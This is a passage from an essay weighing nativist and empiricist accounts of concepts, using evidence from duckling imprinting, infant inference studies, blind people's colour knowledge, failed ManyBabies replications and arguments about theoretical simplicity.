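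Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik (2016) tested a more abstract concept, SAME, in ducklings. Soon after hatching, each bird spent a short time with a moving pair of objects that were alike or different in shape or colour. It then chose between two new pairs, one alike and one different. About two thirds of the 113 ducklings that chose followed the pair with the relation they had seen before. A duckling that had followed two spheres, for example, followed two pyramids rather than a cube and a box.

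Researchers dispute whether imprinting is learning, but the dispute matters little here, because the experience could only determine which relation the duckling followed. To apply that relation to new shapes, the duckling already needed some way of representing it. The design also excludes learning by reward, whereas other animals had needed long training with rewards to do anything similar. Critics questioned the statistics and the interpretation. A duckling could also succeed by registering how varied a pair is, since two unlike shapes are more varied than two like ones. That would still be a response to something abstract, but it would not require the thought that one thing is the same as another.

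### Reasoning by elimination

A child who has never heard the words "or" and "not" cannot have learned the corresponding concepts from them. Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) therefore tested babies of twelve and nineteen months, who know few or no words for logical relations. The babies watched films of two toys whose tops looked alike. A cup scooped up one toy from behind a screen, with only its top showing, so the babies could not tell which toy it was. They then saw one of the toys still behind the screen, from which an adult would conclude that the other was in the cup. The babies looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the wrong toy. Their pupils had also widened more at the point where they could work out which toy it held than in films that required no inference.

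The babies may have had the thought "this one or that one, and not this one". But they could also have guessed which toy was in the cup and changed their minds when they saw that toy elsewhere, which would not require representing two open possibilities. Shilpa Mody and Carey had reported in 2016 that two-and-a-half-year-olds failed a related task. An adult hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, then showed the child that one cup was empty. The best choice was the other cup in that pair, which had to hold a sticker. Three-year-olds tended to choose it, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. Either babies have a form of OR that they cannot yet use to guide their choices, or they respond to the films using something simpler.

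### Colour and appearance without sight

Locke told of a studious blind man who thought hard about colours and said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke believed no one could get closer to understanding scarlet without seeing it. Studies of people blind from birth test whether learning a concept requires the corresponding sensations.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described their study of a blind girl, Kelli, in a 1985 book. When told to "look up", blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back, but Kelli raised her hands. She had worked out that "look" meant exploring by touch for her, and she knew that other people looked with their eyes. She also came to understand that physical things have colours and ideas do not.

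Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults in 2021. The blind participants agreed less with the others about the colours of particular things, but they had the same understanding of which things come in a consistent colour, such as that two lemons are more likely to match than two cars. Both groups also reasoned in the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island, expecting natural things of one kind to share a colour more often than manufactured ones. In an earlier study, blind and sighted people agreed more about the shapes of animals than about their colours, even though colour is easier to put into words. Bedny and colleagues concluded that blind people infer much of what they know about how animals look from the kind of animal, rather than simply memorising what others tell them.

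An empiricist can reply that language is also experience. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan (2019) showed that the patterns of words occurring together in written text carry a good deal of information about how animals look, and suggested that blind people could learn from such patterns. This reply is available to an empiricist who relies on general learning from whatever input there is. It helps Prinz less, because he holds that concepts consist of stored perceptions, and a blind person's concept RED contains no perceptions of red. He could say that she has a different concept, built from what she has heard and touched. But although she does not know what red looks like, she can think and reason about red things, which is much of what sighted people do with the concept.

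These findings give nativism only limited support, because blind people hear about colours all their lives. If anything here is unlearned, it is more likely to be a framework for thinking about kinds of things and why they have their properties than a concept of any colour.

### Findings that did not replicate

Many of the best-known infant experiments each tested about sixteen babies in one laboratory. In 2015 researchers founded the ManyBabies consortium to test important findings in many laboratories at once. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that babies' preference for the melodic speech adults use with them was replicated across 67 laboratories. Several later projects found no effect, or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. None of these tested object permanence, but three concern abstract concepts.

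In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the babies could reach for one of these two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Some nativists took such results as a sign of unlearned moral concepts. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories, with 567 babies in the final analysis, and reported the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Only 49 per cent of the babies who saw the climber chose the helper, about what chance would predict.

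Defenders point to other versions of the experiment. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 babies online in three experiments. In the first, babies looked more at a puppet that had returned a lost ball than at one that had taken it away. But the preference became doubtful or disappeared if a puppet behaved out of character even once. Woo and colleagues add that the published studies, including the failures, still show a preference for helpers when combined. Such combined results tend to be larger than the effects found in planned replications across many laboratories, so they are weak evidence against Lucca's results. Even if babies reliably prefer helpers, that is far from having the concept JUSTICE.

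The second project concerns the relation that the ducklings seemed to track. Gary Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-olds who had heard two minutes of sequences such as "ga ti ti" listened longer to "wo fe wo" than to "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the sixteen babies in the first experiment did so. The syllables were new, so the babies must have noticed which positions held the same syllable. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with new syllables in 30 laboratories. It analysed data from 650 babies between five and twelve months old and found strong evidence of no effect. Neither age nor growing up with more than one language made a difference.

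The third project asked whether toddlers take account of what other people know, one of the abilities nativists attribute to the core system for agents. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, 703 adults took account of whether a character knew the relevant facts when they looked ahead to where the character would go. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted pattern, although pilot studies had shown that toddlers could anticipate an action from its goal.

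Carey holds that success on a task is good evidence for an ability, whereas failure may only show that a child lacks something else the task requires, such as memory or self-control. This is reasonable for a single task, but if nativists counted every success and excused every failure, no experiment could count against their theory. The failures in these projects also differ from a child's failure on a hard task, because the researchers used methods that had apparently worked, or close variations on them. The results therefore cast doubt on the original successes.

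These results do not establish empiricism either. McMillan and colleagues stress that even with thousands of babies, nobody can be sure whether longer looking means surprise, interest, confusion or preference. Other measures have not yet settled the matter. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (*No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, 2025) showed 21 babies four kinds of unexpected event, including solid objects passing through each other, and checked whether their pupils widened. They found no clear response, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

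### Whether simplicity favours empiricism

Empiricists often argue, as Locke and Prinz did, that when the evidence is mixed we should favor their theory because it is simpler. Bogartz and colleagues argue similarly about babies. Everyone accepts that babies sometimes prefer new things and sometimes familiar ones, so if these preferences explain their looking times, we need not also credit them with knowledge of hidden objects.

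Some critics of nativism have demanded even stronger evidence. Margolis and Laurence report that Nelson Goodman did not think nativism about language worth discussing until somebody had raised infants without any language to hear. They reply that nobody requires this kind of proof for other scientific theories. The germ theory of disease won acceptance because it explained many facts better than its rivals, and they think nativism should be judged the same way.

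They also argue that empiricism is simpler only in that it posits fewer unlearned mechanisms. A child with a specialised mechanism may have far fewer possibilities to consider, which would make her learning simpler. Nobody has shown that having fewer mechanisms matters more than having an easier learning task.

Experiments on rats count against the theory that animals learn by one general law of association. Under such a law, rats should connect an illness with whatever they noticed just before it, whether a taste, a sight or a sound. Rats that fall ill after drinking flavoured water learn to avoid the taste, even if the illness comes hours later, but ignore sights and sounds that were just as good a guide. If the punishment is an electric shock, they learn from sights and sounds, but only if the shock comes within seconds. Vampire bats, which eat only blood, do not learn to avoid tastes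 at all, although closely related bats with a varied diet do.

Simplicity can still matter when two theories explain the facts about equally well. An empiricist about JUSTICE can fairly appeal to it now that the hill experiment has failed to replicate in a large study. The appeal is much weaker for OBJECT, because a chick that has only seen hidden things move elsewhere, and still expects them to stay put, is not making the simplest generalisation from its experience.
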